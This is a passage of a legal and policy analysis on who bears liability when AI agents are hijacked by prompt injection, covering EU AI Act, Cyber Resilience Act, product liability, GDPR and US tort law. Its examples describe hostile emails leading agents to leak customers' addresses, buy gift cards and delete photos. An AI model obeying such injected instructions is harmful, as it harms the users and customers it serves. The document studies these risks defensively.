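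If the customer approved the purchase, the case for a refund is weak. Users of OpenAI's new wallet see the merchant, items, total and card before they confirm with a face or fingerprint, according to OpenAI's release notes (2026). A customer who did this for €600 of gift cards consented to them, however inattentively. Link, the Stripe payment service that Muse can use, also has users approve the amount of each purchase through its agent wallet. These checks prevent some fraud but also produce the record a bank would use to refuse a claim. OpenAI says the card's protections for qualifying disputes still apply, which leaves open whether a hijacked purchase qualifies.

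The hardest case is a standing permission. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) describes a scheme in which users set spending caps, permitted merchants and approval requirements, while Visa handles fraud detection, refunds and chargebacks (reversals of disputed card payments). If the customer had allowed purchases of up to €700 anywhere, the bank would say the gift cards fell within the permission, and the customer would say they had agreed only to a lampshade. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, addresses this with signed records of what the user asked for. These would make the dispute easy to resolve if the request was for "a lampshade for under €40", but would help little if it was for "whatever I need".

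Someone also has to bear the loss from a chargeback. In online card payments it is often the merchant, so the shop that sold the gift cards may pay for an attack on software it has never heard of. If the buyer's bank authenticated the buyer, the bank usually pays instead.

The extra cover that comes with agent purchases addresses other problems. PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp* lists Link's protections as cover for damage, loss and theft, free returns, price drop protection and a refund guarantee, with limits of £250 to £1,000 per claim. PPC Land doubts that these limits apply to the American cover because they are in pounds. Free returns would help with an unwanted purchase but hardly with gift cards that a thief has already spent.

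The UK rules suggest a way round the argument about authorisation. They require a refund for customers whom a fraudster deceived into approving a transfer, and they split the cost equally between the sending and receiving banks. In November 2025, EU legislators provisionally agreed on a narrower refund, for customers deceived by someone impersonating their bank. Neither scheme covers the gift cards, which the customer bought by card from a real shop. But the UK rules show that lawmakers can require refunds for payments the victim approved, and can divide the cost between two firms in fixed shares without deciding which was at fault.

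Lost money is also the easiest loss to return. If the agent had instead forwarded the customer's medical letters to a stranger, a bank could not have reversed the disclosure, and no rule of this kind would have capped the customer's loss.

### Employees are in a different position

Employers can choose the agent, set its permissions centrally, train their staff and limit how many approvals each person handles, but nobody does these things for consumers. When an employee approves a bad action, the employer, not the employee, usually bears the loss.

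Training alone probably doesn't make employees good at approving requests all day. Suppose the retailer's staff approved every reply from the agent with wide access and caught 13.6% of successful injections, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands. The success rate with the weaker model would fall from 1% to about 0.86%, and the chance of at least one breach in 100 attempts from 63% to 58%. If staff caught only 5%, as tired testers did, that chance would be about 62%. Reviewing replies to 50,000 emails a month, at one minute each, would also take more than five full-time employees. Staff would do better to approve only the rare cases where they have a specific thing to check, such as a reply to an address that isn't on file. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

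Payment law also protects businesses less than consumers. Regulation E covers only accounts held for personal, family or household purposes, and the EU directive lets banks and business customers agree to drop the €50 cap. If the retailer's own purchasing agent bought the gift cards, the retailer's ability to recover the money would depend on its contract with the bank.

### What users do control

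Consumers can reasonably decide which accounts to connect, because no one else knows what those accounts are worth to them. *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* reports that Hed Kovetz, a cybersecurity expert, told CBS News in October 2026 that they would not give Muse or Dots access to email or banking. Many buyers will find that too strict, since email is much of what makes such an agent useful. Read-only access to email, or a separate card with a low limit, keeps some of the benefit. The card limit works like the retailer's €200 refund ceiling, and the card issuer enforces it.

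Users do not control everything that follows from connecting an account. According to Xcelcor, they currently cannot view or delete a dot's individual memories. In March 2026, an American court temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping agent from logging in to Amazon accounts on their owners' behalf. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) explains that the court did not consider the owners' permission sufficient because Amazon had not given its own. The case is on appeal.

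Users also choose what to delegate. A request for one lampshade under €40 gives the agent less room to act than a request to sort out the living room, and it leaves better evidence if something goes wrong. But a narrow request doesn't excuse the seller from checking what the agent does, because the attacker's instructions don't come from the user.

Quick reporting is perhaps the fairest thing to ask of users. It needs no technical skill, it limits further losses, and payment law already gives customers a financial reason to do it. But users can report an incident only if they know it happened. A €600 purchase appears on the next card statement, while a forwarded medical letter appears only in the agent's activity log, which the user may not think to open.

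## Duties that EU law fixes along the supply chain

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, exempts people using AI for purely personal purposes from deployers' obligations, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the amended text. A customer whose personal agent obeys a hidden instruction at home therefore has no duties under the Act. The companies that supply agents have duties, as do many organisations that use them at work. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess job applicants or borrowers. A second law, the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security rules for software and devices sold in the EU.

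Nobody can remove prompt injection from current models, so a duty to eliminate the weakness would in effect ban every product that has it. A duty to reduce it proportionately lets a company sell the product but leaves some risk with whoever is exposed to it. Nearly all the AI Act's duties that bear on prompt injection require proportionate reduction, but the Cyber Resilience Act is less clear.

### Which role each company holds

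The AI Act assigns duties by role, and its roles don't quite match the parties in the retailer's chain. The provider of an AI system is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The software firm is the provider if it sells the agent as its own product. If the retailer commissioned the agent and runs it under the shop's name, the retailer may be both provider and deployer. The company that trained the model has separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model, one that can do many tasks and that others can build into their systems.

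A cloud platform provider has no role of its own under the AI Act unless it also supplies a model or a system. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) points out that the Act barely considers these platforms, although they host large numbers of models and could be pivotal for monitoring risks. The paper comes from the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank whose members include regulators and technology companies.

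A deployer can take on the provider's duties after it has bought a system. The European Commission's *Article 25*, the official text as amended, lists three ways this happens: the deployer puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. If the retailer's support agent were allowed to decide which customers may pay in instalments, the retailer would become the provider of a high-risk system, because the Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. The software firm would then no longer be that system's provider.

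The software firm might still have to help. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July 2026 law usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, the original provider must give the new provider enough documentation, access for testing, and information about "known limitations and failure modes". For an agent, these would surely include the kinds of hostile email that it obeyed in tests. The Omnibus also lets authorities fine companies that fail to do this up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. But the duty disappears if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody should change its system into a high-risk one. Most firms will presumably say so in their terms. A retailer that adds credit decisions anyway would then have all of a provider's duties and no right to help under this rule.

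According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its July 2025 guidelines, a company that fine-tunes a GPAI model (trains it further on its own data) becomes a GPAI provider only in exceptional cases. The guidelines' rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. A software firm that fine-tunes a model on its customers' old support emails will use far less than that.

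### What a model provider must disclose

Since August 2025, GPAI model providers have had to give information to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires this information to give those companies a good understanding of the model's "capabilities and limitations", which plainly include susceptibility to prompt injection. However, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII* lists minimum contents such as intended tasks, acceptable-use policies, architecture, input formats, licence and training data, but not attack test results. A provider could complete every item without mentioning attacks and argue that it had done enough, though a company could reasonably reply that the broader wording about limitations covers them.

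Regulators are entitled to more information about a model than the firms that use it. Providers must record their testing process and evaluation results and give them on request to the AI Office (the Commission's enforcement body) and national authorities. A firm deciding whether to connect the model to 2 million customers' orders may have only the test results that the provider chooses to publish.

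The voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (July 2025) narrows this gap a little. Providers that signed its transparency chapter promised to answer downstream companies' requests for further information they need, normally within 14 days. The software firm can therefore ask for attack success rates on tool use, though the provider may withhold what it considers a trade secret. Signing the Code has limited legal effect, as the European Union noted in the Omnibus, and does not create a presumption that a provider complies with the Act.

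The retailer has no right to this information if it is only a deployer, so it has to ask the software firm. Providers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, don't have to supply the documentation unless their model poses systemic risk. Article 53 only requires providers to disclose information, not to make their models more robust.

### Testing models with systemic risk

The Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable models, those that pose systemic risk. It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, which reproduces the provision, these providers must evaluate their models with methods "reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, to identify and mitigate systemic risks.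 Nasr and colleagues' study makes it hard to call a fixed list of old attacks state of the art. The providers must also report serious incidents to the AI Office and keep the model and its infrastructure adequately secure, but none of these duties requires them to eliminate a risk.

These duties apply more to jailbreaks than to injections. The Code's safety chapter names four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, offensive hacking and harmful manipulation. A user might jailbreak a model to get help with a weapon, so signatories promise safeguards that are sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, and the Code gives jailbreaking as an example. A hostile email that gets one shop's agent to reveal an address is not a systemic risk on any ordinary reading, though one that worked on a hundred thousand agents might be. The definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's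 *Article 55* covers serious effects on public security or fundamental rights that can spread "at scale across the value chain", but it also requires the risk to be specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. Hostile emails also work on weaker models, usually more easily, so a provider could argue that the definition doesn't fit.

### Acceptable residual risk in high-risk systems

The Act deals with residual risk most directly in its rules for high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, the provider of such a system must manage each hazard until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". The provider must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible and, where appropriate, add controls for "risks that cannot be eliminated".

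EU lawmakers did not define "acceptable" or specify who decides what is acceptable. In practice the provider decides first, and a regulator may later disagree. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* interprets the term using an older principle of safety regulation, that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. In British safety law, this means taking a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Learned Hand's test is more lenient because it lets a company skip a precaution that costs even slightly more than it saves.

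In the earlier example, once the agent could reach only the sender's own order, the better model cost the retailer €500 a year and saved it €180. Hand's test does not require the retailer to use it. If the agent were high-risk, a regulator could reasonably hold that €500 is not grossly disproportionate to €180 and expect the software firm to use the better model. The words "technically feasible" might set an even stricter standard, since they don't mention cost, but Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design or information.

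Providers of high-risk systems must also test them against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that each provider sets in advance. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring a maximum attack success rate, and the Coalition for Secure AI's voluntary framework does not set one either. The European standards that might supply common thresholds are late.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties" to change what they do or how well they do it. This sounds stricter than the rule on ordinary errors and faults, which requires systems only to be "as resilient as possible". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) draws a similar line between changes in a model's output caused by an adversary and those caused by, say, a shift in the data. But technical solutions need only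 be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, and measures against inputs designed to make the model err, which should include hostile emails, apply "where appropriate". The law firm Lewis Silkin sees an element of proportionality here. That seems the only workable reading, since a strict one that ruled out any successful attack would ban every high-risk system that relies on a language model to read strangers' text.

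Deployers of high-risk systems are entitled to better information than the retailer gets about its support agent. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 13 Transparency and Provision of Information to Deployers* quotes the requirement that such systems come with "concise, complete, correct" instructions. These must state the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested and the deployer can expect, along with known circumstances that could affect it. If a provider knew its system failed against adaptive attackers and left this out, it would struggle to call its instructions complete.

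### What deployers of high-risk systems must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the instructions, assign oversight to competent people with real authority, monitor the system, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If they identify a serious incident, they must immediately inform the provider and then the authorities. These are duties of care and attention, so a deployer can fulfil all of them and still suffer a successful attack.

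A deployer must suspend the system if it has reason to believe that using it as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act relies here on the EU's product safety rules, which count a product as presenting a risk only when the danger goes beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its intended use. A permanent weakness therefore does not always require suspension, even though everyone who deploys an agent that reads outside email has some reason to expect danger from the first day. A deployer that knows about a 0.1% attack success rate from the instructions can keep the system running, but it should suspend the system if attacks start to succeed far more often than the instructions led it to expect.

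Anthropic's test of permission prompts suggests that human oversight may add little protection if overseers only approve the agent's requests one after another. Overseers also need the power to switch the system off.

### A rule written with jailbreaks in mind

The most explicit EU rule on responsibility for jailbreaks concerns sexual images. Since 2 December 2026, the European Union's Omnibus has banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. A provider that did not intend this use breaks the ban only if the output is foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct reported misuse.

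The Omnibus's explanatory recitals require less than the near-perfection that "reliably" might suggest. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and either prevent such output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, taking into account foreseeable ways around them. When users find a new way around the safeguards, the provider must take reasonable corrective measures. A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system for the purpose of making such material.

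This is a sensible way to treat a weakness that nobody can remove. The provider has to keep up with the state of the art and respond to reports, anyone who deliberately misuses the system is responsible for doing so, and a deployer that accidentally produces a prohibited image has not broken the ban. But this approach depends on a jailbreak having a culpable user inside the system. In an indirect injection, the attacker is outside the system, and the deployer may have greatly increased the harm by giving the agent access it didn't need. A similar rule for injections would also need a duty to limit the agent's access.

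### Fines without compensation

All these rules govern how much risk may remain, not who pays when it causes harm. Even if a provider judges a residual risk acceptable and a regulator agrees, the Act does not specify who bears that risk. The lamp customer whose address went to a stranger can complain to an authority, which may investigate. If the AI Office then fines the provider, the fine goes into the EU's general budget, not to the customer.

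The Act also does not divide losses between companies. Article 25 lets a company that puts its name on a high-risk system agree with the original provider to allocate the Act's obligations differently, but this concerns who does the compliance work. Compensation depends on other laws, including the revised Product Liability Directive, under which evidence of a breach of the AI Act may help an injured person's case.

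### The Cyber Resilience Act and "known exploitable" weaknesses

The Cyber Resilience Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, covers "products with digital elements", meaning software and devices that companies sell in the EU. Most of its duties fall on manufacturers and start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to sell products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", provide security appropriate to the risks, exercise due diligence on components from other suppliers, and deal with vulnerabilities that emerge after sale. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns of someone actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product has had to warn the authorities within 24 hours.

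Whether the Act covers a model that a product reaches over the internet depends largely on who designed the model. Remote processing counts as part of a product if the manufacturer designed the software for it, or had it designed under its own responsibility, and the product would lose one of its functions without it. People install OpenAI's Atlas browser, and it depends on OpenAI's own models, so those models are probably part of the product. If the retailer installed the software firm's agent on its own machines, the agent would probably be a product too, but the remote model would probably not be part of it, because another company designed the model. If the firm offers the agent purely as an online service, the Act probably doesn't apply to the agent. If the firm packages an open model inside software that it sells, the model is a component, and the firm must exercise due diligence on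 it.

As a result, one company may have to address a model's weakness under the Act while another company using the same model does not. This has some logic, because the manufacturer in each case is responsible for what it controls. But a retailer comparing two agents would probably not guess that its supplier's legal duties depend on whether the agent is installed software or an online service.

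For products that the Act covers, the ban on "known exploitable vulnerabilities" is hard to interpret. The Act defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could use effectively "under practical operational conditions". Prompt injection is certainly known, and if the whole class counted as one vulnerability, nobody could lawfully sell an agent that reads untrusted text. Legislators probably did not intend that. The requirement applies "where applicable" and on the basis of the manufacturer's own risk assessment, which leaves room for a narrower reading.

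Under one narrower reading, each working attack would count as a vulnerability. If the software firm's testers found a type of email that made the agent send out strangers' addresses, the firm would have to stop that attack before selling the agent. Compliance would be easy to check, but this reading would reward firms that know of fewer attacks because they test less. Stopping one attack also does little if a slightly reworded email still works.

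It makes more sense to look at what an attacker can achieve against the whole product. The retailer's agent would then pass if it could reach only the sender's own order, but not if it could reach all orders. On this reading, the manufacturer can comply through design even though it can't fix the model, and the legal duty falls where engineers have the most control. The drawback is that some useful agents, such as a general browsing agent logged in to a user's accounts, would be hard to sell lawfully. Regulators will have to choose between such readings before December 2027.

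The European Union's Omnibus confirms that a high-risk AI system covered by the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act if it fulfils the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements. A lenient reading of "known exploitable" in the Cyber Resilience Act would therefore also make Article 15 easier to satisfy.

How often a manufacturer would report prompt injection depends on what counts as one vulnerability. If all prompt injection counts as one, the manufacturer could report it once and have little more to say until it found a better defence, whereas counting every successful attack text separately could mean daily reports for a popular agent. Authorities would learn most from something in between, such as a report whenever an attack reaches a new kind of data or works across many customers.

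### The timetable as it stands

The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus entered into force six days earlier and postponed them, because the technical standards and many of the national authorities weren't ready. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* stresses that the Omnibus did not suspend the duties already in force, including those of providers of general-purpose AI models.

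| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First bans, and a duty to support staff's understanding of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of GPAI model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine GPAI model providers; the duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI |
| 11 September 2026 | Reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material |
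| 2 August 2027 | GPAI duties extend to models on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit |
| 11 December 2027 | Remaining duties under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

For the first year after GPAI model providers' duties took effect, the Commission could not fine providers that ignored them. It can now fine such providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

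High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply don't have to comply until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The European Union's Omnibus doesn't specify whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change. It probably should count, because a new model can behave quite differently under attack. But then a firm that switches to a more robust model would take on the full set of duties, while one that keeps an old, weak model would avoid them.

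### What applies to the retailer

The retailer's agent is probably not high-risk. According to the National Law Review, the listed uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The agent's tasks, answering complaints about parcels and refunding up to €200, don't resemble any of these. The rules on acceptable residual risk, resilience to attack, instructions and deployers' conduct would therefore not apply to it even after December 2027.

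The company with the fraud agent is probably in the same position, since the credit category expressly excludes systems that detect financial fraud. In the invented example, a successful prompt injection against that agent could expose every customer's records. The Act classifies a system mainly by its purpose, but the risk from prompt injection depends more on what the system can access.

That leaves the retailer's chain with two fairly light duties under the AI Act, neither of which would stop a hostile email. The software firm must design the agent so that people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* applies this duty to chatbots and AI agents. The firm and the retailer must also both take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, a duty that the Omnibus softened and that no longer implies any guaranteed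 level of knowledge.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, is probably more important for this agent. It requires the retailer, and the software firm if it handles customers' data on the retailer's behalf, to keep personal data as secure as the risk warrants, taking into account the state of the art and the cost. This law too requires reducing risk proportionately. The retailer would find it hard to defend letting its agent search every order if a €20,000 change would have prevented that.

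### Gaps in sharing information and incidents

The AI Act does not clearly oblige anyone to warn the retailer when an attack works on another shop's agent that runs on the same model. Even if the model provider learned in May that a hostile email had worked on the other shop's agent, the retailer's agent would still obey the same email in June. Meyers and colleagues identify GPAI models without systemic risk as the largest gap, because their providers have no duty to monitor them after release or to exchange information about serious incidents with the companies that build on them. Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office and national authorities, but not to their customers.

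High-risk systems are somewhat better covered. Article 25 requires the provider of such a system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and help the provider needs to comply. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, Schnurr (2026) suggests that suppliers could share known vulnerabilities, safeguards and patches, as well as incidents in other systems that use the same component. The retailer would need that incident information in June. But the Act does not separately require companies in the chain to cooperate when a provider investigates an incident, so their cooperation depends on the written agreement.

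Even that agreement may not reach the model provider. A firm that obtains a model through a cloud platform often has no contract with the company that trained it, and Schnurr notes that the firm may not know all of its upstream suppliers. Schnurr proposes that companies pass information along the chain, with each one answering to its direct customer. This is more practical than expecting the firm to sign agreements with companies it can't identify, but it is slow, and an attacker whose hostile email works on one agent can send it to a thousand others the same day.

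Schnurr also recommends binding only suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system, and letting suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms. Large suppliers would welcome both limits, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared. To prevent abuse, Schnurr would ignore such an exclusion where the supplier knew of and accepted the high-risk use. Otherwise, model providers could opt out of the duty while still earning money from the customers it was meant to help.

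Suppliers have one good reason to be cautious about sharing details, because a description of a working injection is almost the attack itself, and sending it to every customer would soon put it in the hands of other attackers. Schnurr suggests giving sensitive details to a regulator or a trusted third party instead. A useful warning about prompt injection could often leave out the text of the attack. The software firm would only need to know that hostile emails were getting agents on a particular model version to look up other people's orders. It could then switch off the lookup tool until the provider had retrained the model.

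Meyers and colleagues propose an industry-wide incident database with standard report forms and protection for trade secrets. Amazon and Microsoft were among the paper's supporters, and a database would cost such companies less than a strict legal duty. Still, it could cover support agents, which the high-risk rules miss, and warn shops that have no contract with one another.

Because supervision is split, a regulator is less likely to be the first to notice an attack on many businesses. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office supervises most systems whose provider also made the underlying model, which would include assistants such as OpenAI's Dots. National authorities supervise most others, including the software firm's agent, while the Commission supervises the model inside it. If the same email hit a thousand shops in ten countries, ten national authorities might each see a few privacy complaints,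 and probably only the model provider would have enough evidence to recognise them as one attack.

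## Who must compensate the injured under current law

Which law, if any, entitles an injured party to compensation depends largely on the kind of loss. In the EU, product liability law covers physical injuries and lost family photos, data protection law covers a customer's address leaked to a stranger, and a company's own losses are mostly left to its contracts. American courts draw similar lines using older doctrines. Legislators and judges designed hardly any of these rules for weaknesses that the maker knows about but can't fix.

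### Software as a product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by defective products, however careful they were. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and a 1985 directive still governs older ones. The new Directive expressly covers software and, according to DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal* (2024), includes developers of AI systems among manufacturers in an explanatory recital. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone develops or supplies it commercially.

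In the retailer's chain, the software firm is a manufacturer. The retailer may be one too if it had the agent designed for it or put its own name on it. The model provider's position depends on whether the model is a "related service", a digital service without which a product can't perform one of its functions. A remote model fits that description well, and related services count as components, so the provider can be liable as the maker of a defective component. The software firm is also liable for a defective model that it chose to build in.

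The software firm might therefore have to pay for the model's defects under the Directive even if it has no safety duty for the model under the Cyber Resilience Act.

### What makes a product defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider all the circumstances, including the product's instructions, its foreseeable uses, the effect of other products connected to it, and any cybersecurity requirements relevant to safety. A product isn't defective merely because someone sells a better one.

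Suppose a family's personal agent reads a hostile email and deletes ten years of photos. The family has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which would be hard without seeing the company's records. Once the claim looks plausible, European Union law lets courts order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include the agent's logs and the company's attack tests. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes a defect. The court also presumes one if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

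### Whether a known flaw can escape liability

Manufacturers have a defence if they prove that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This development-risk defence covers, for example, a side effect that no existing test could have revealed. Prompt injection, however, is a known problem. Willison was writing about it in 2022, and the laboratories themselves call it unsolved. Because the wording concerns whether a defect could be discovered, not whether it could be repaired, the defence does not seem to cover a known but unfixable flaw.

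The new Directive also extends the period for judging knowledge to include what science could discover while the product remained under the manufacturer's control. A company that can still update its software has that control, so a new attack technique that researchers publish in March would count against an online agent still running in June.

An English judgment on the 1985 directive suggests that a provider could not escape liability by arguing that each successful email exposes a separate defect, which nobody could have discovered before the attacker wrote it. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), 114 people had caught hepatitis C from infected blood. Doctors knew that some donations carried the virus but, for at least part of the period, had no test that could find it in a particular bag. The judge, Burton, held that the defence was unavailable once the risk was known, even if nobody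 could tell which bags were infected. By analogy, knowing that some emails will get through is enough to rule out the defence.

Model providers' more promising argument is that the model is not defective. If no company can build a model that always resists hostile text, perhaps nobody is entitled to expect one. Burton rejected this reasoning for blood and treated it as irrelevant whether anyone could have avoided the risk. But in *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), a case about an artificial hip whose steel shaft broke, another English judge held that safety is relative and that avoidability can matter.

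Germany's Federal Court of Justice took a useful middle position in a 2009 case about airbags that inflated when a car hit potholes. If a maker can't avoid a risk, the court would weigh the kind, extent and likelihood of harm against the product's benefits to judge whether the maker should have sold the product at all.

That test suits agents because the outcome depends on what they can do. A provider whose model resists attacks about as well as any on the market can reasonably argue that the model alone isn't defective. The company that built the family's agent has a weaker argument, because it could have kept deleted files for 30 days without any advance in AI. The hard cases are agents that would be useless without dangerous access. Finding such a product defective would make companies pay for losses they couldn't prevent, while finding it not defective would leave those losses with the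 family.

### The component maker's defence

A component maker is not liable if it proves that the defect in the finished product is attributable to that product's design or to its manufacturer's instructions. Model providers will probably rely on this defence often. In the photo case, a provider that sold its model to a separate developer would point to the assistant's unrestricted power to delete. The developer would answer that anyone building an email assistant needs a model that doesn't follow instructions contained in emails.

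Both could be right, and the Directive doesn't specify whether "attributable" means wholly or partly attributable. If a partial cause is enough, the defence would excuse the provider in most cases of this kind, since a better design could nearly always have reduced the damage. A narrower reading would keep the provider liable whenever its model fell below what buyers could expect. The argument doesn't arise when one company supplies both the model and the agent, as OpenAI does with Dots.

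### The attacker, and claims between companies

Under the Directive, a manufacturer's liability isn't reduced when the damage results from both a defect and a third party's act. This rule matters a great deal for prompt injection, where an attacker is always at fault, but it helps claimants only after they have established a defect. The injured person's own fault can reduce liability, so a company might blame a user who chose "always allow" against its advice.

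Where several companies are liable, the family can collect the full amount from any of them. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer or authorised representative in the EU is also liable. Whoever pays can claim from the others under national law. As an exception to protect small software makers, a manufacturer can validly waive this right against a small firm whose component it builds into its product. A retailer that sold an agent under its own name might sign such a waiver for a small supplier and end up bearing the whole loss.

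No contract can limit what the injured person recovers under the Directive. If a European contract included the $100 cap in OpenAI's terms of use, the cap would not reduce the family's claim for the photos. Contracts between companies can limit what one recovers from the other, so a software firm that compensates the family in full may recover very little from its model provider.

### Losses the Directive leaves out

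Under the Directive, only natural persons can claim compensation, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for work. They can also claim financial losses that result from any of these. A leaked address doesn't qualify by itself, because disclosing data doesn't destroy or corrupt it.

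The Directive excludes business losses even when they look like private ones. *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026) gives the example of a sales team whose agent wrongly merges two customer records and erases a customer's history. The Directive would not cover this loss because the company used the data for work. The family could claim for its photos, but a photographer who lost a client's wedding pictures in the same attack could not.

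### Compensation for leaked data

The GDPR fills part of the gap. Anyone who suffers material or non-material damage because of a GDPR infringement can claim compensation from the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, or from a processor, which handles it on the controller's behalf. The retailer is the controller of its customers' data, and the software firm is presumably a processor. A processor is liable only if it broke the duties the GDPR places on processors or acted outside the controller's instructions. Each company responsible for the damage owes the customer the full amount, and one that pays in full can recover the others' shares from them.

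The model provider may not be liable at all. If the cloud platform runs the model and the provider never receives the emails, the provider processes no customer data, so the customer has no claim against it under the GDPR.

The GDPR requires appropriate rather than perfect security. The EU's Court of Justice applied this standard in a 2023 case about Bulgaria's tax agency, after hackers had published data on millions of people. The Court held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the agency had to prove its security was appropriate. The agency could not avoid liability merely because criminals had caused the breach. The Court also accepted that a well-founded fear of future misuse can count as damage.

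The retailer's hijacked agent sent the customer's address itself and was not broken into, but this alone would probably not prove that the retailer's security was inadequate. The Court of Justice considered a similar case in January 2024, in which staff at a German electronics shop had handed one customer's contract, with bank and income details, to another customer who had jumped the queue. The court held that this mistake was not enough by itself to prove inadequate security.

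As a result, the lamp customer should win if the retailer gave its agent needless access to every order, but may well lose if the retailer took sensible precautions and the email still got through. The customer therefore bears the loss that nobody could reasonably prevent. The Product Liability Directive's stricter rule would shift that loss to the companies if it covered leaked data, but the EU limited the rule to other kinds of damage.

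| Loss caused by a hijacked agent | Product Liability Directive | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| A violent former partner finds a customer through a leaked address and injures them | Probably, if the agent was defective | Yes, if security was inadequate |
| Leaked address, with distress but no illness | No | Yes, if security was inadequate |
| Personal agent deletes family photos | Yes, if the agent was defective | Possibly, if the AI company's security was inadequate |
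| Personal agent spends €600 on gift cards | Probably not, as a purely financial loss | Only if a data protection infringement caused it |
| Retailer's lost sales and repair costs | No | No |

Small individual claims can still add up. In 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice indicated that about €100 could be appropriate for people whose Facebook data strangers had collected, even if their only harm was losing control of it. If one in fifty of the retailer's 2 million customers recovered that amount, the total would be €4 million, equal to the full cost of a breach assumed in the earlier estimate.

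### American product liability

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House wants lawsuits, not new rules, to keep AI safe, but experts doubt that existing US law covers rogue agents. State judges make most of this law, so it varies by state. Many courts draw on the Restatements, summaries of case law published by the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers and judges.

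Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, from 1965, makes sellers strictly liable for unreasonably dangerous defective products. Its comment k exempts sellers of products that are "quite incapable of being made safe for their intended and ordinary use" if they prepare the products properly and give adequate warnings. The classic example is the early rabies vaccine, which could cause serious harm but protected people from a fatal disease.

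A model provider could claim that these words describe prompt injection exactly, and it has published plenty of warnings. But courts have mostly limited the exemption to drugs, vaccines and medical devices, where going without the product may mean death, whereas a retailer that can't use an AI agent can hire more staff. The software firm would have an even weaker case, because an agent that can search every order is avoidably unsafe. The exemption also covers only strict liability, so a careless provider could still be liable for negligence.

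The Restatement (Third), published in 1998, treats a design as defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Many states require claimants to show such an alternative, though others look at what consumers expect. Against the software firm, the claimant can easily point to an agent that can reach only the sender's own order, for €20,000 a year. Against the model provider, the claimant needs a more robust model that would have done the same job at a reasonable cost. Models differed widely on the Gray Swan benchmark, so a rival's model could serve as evidence of a reasonable alternative, if it suits the task. This test would put pressure mainly on providers with less robust models, and very little on the provider with the most robust one.

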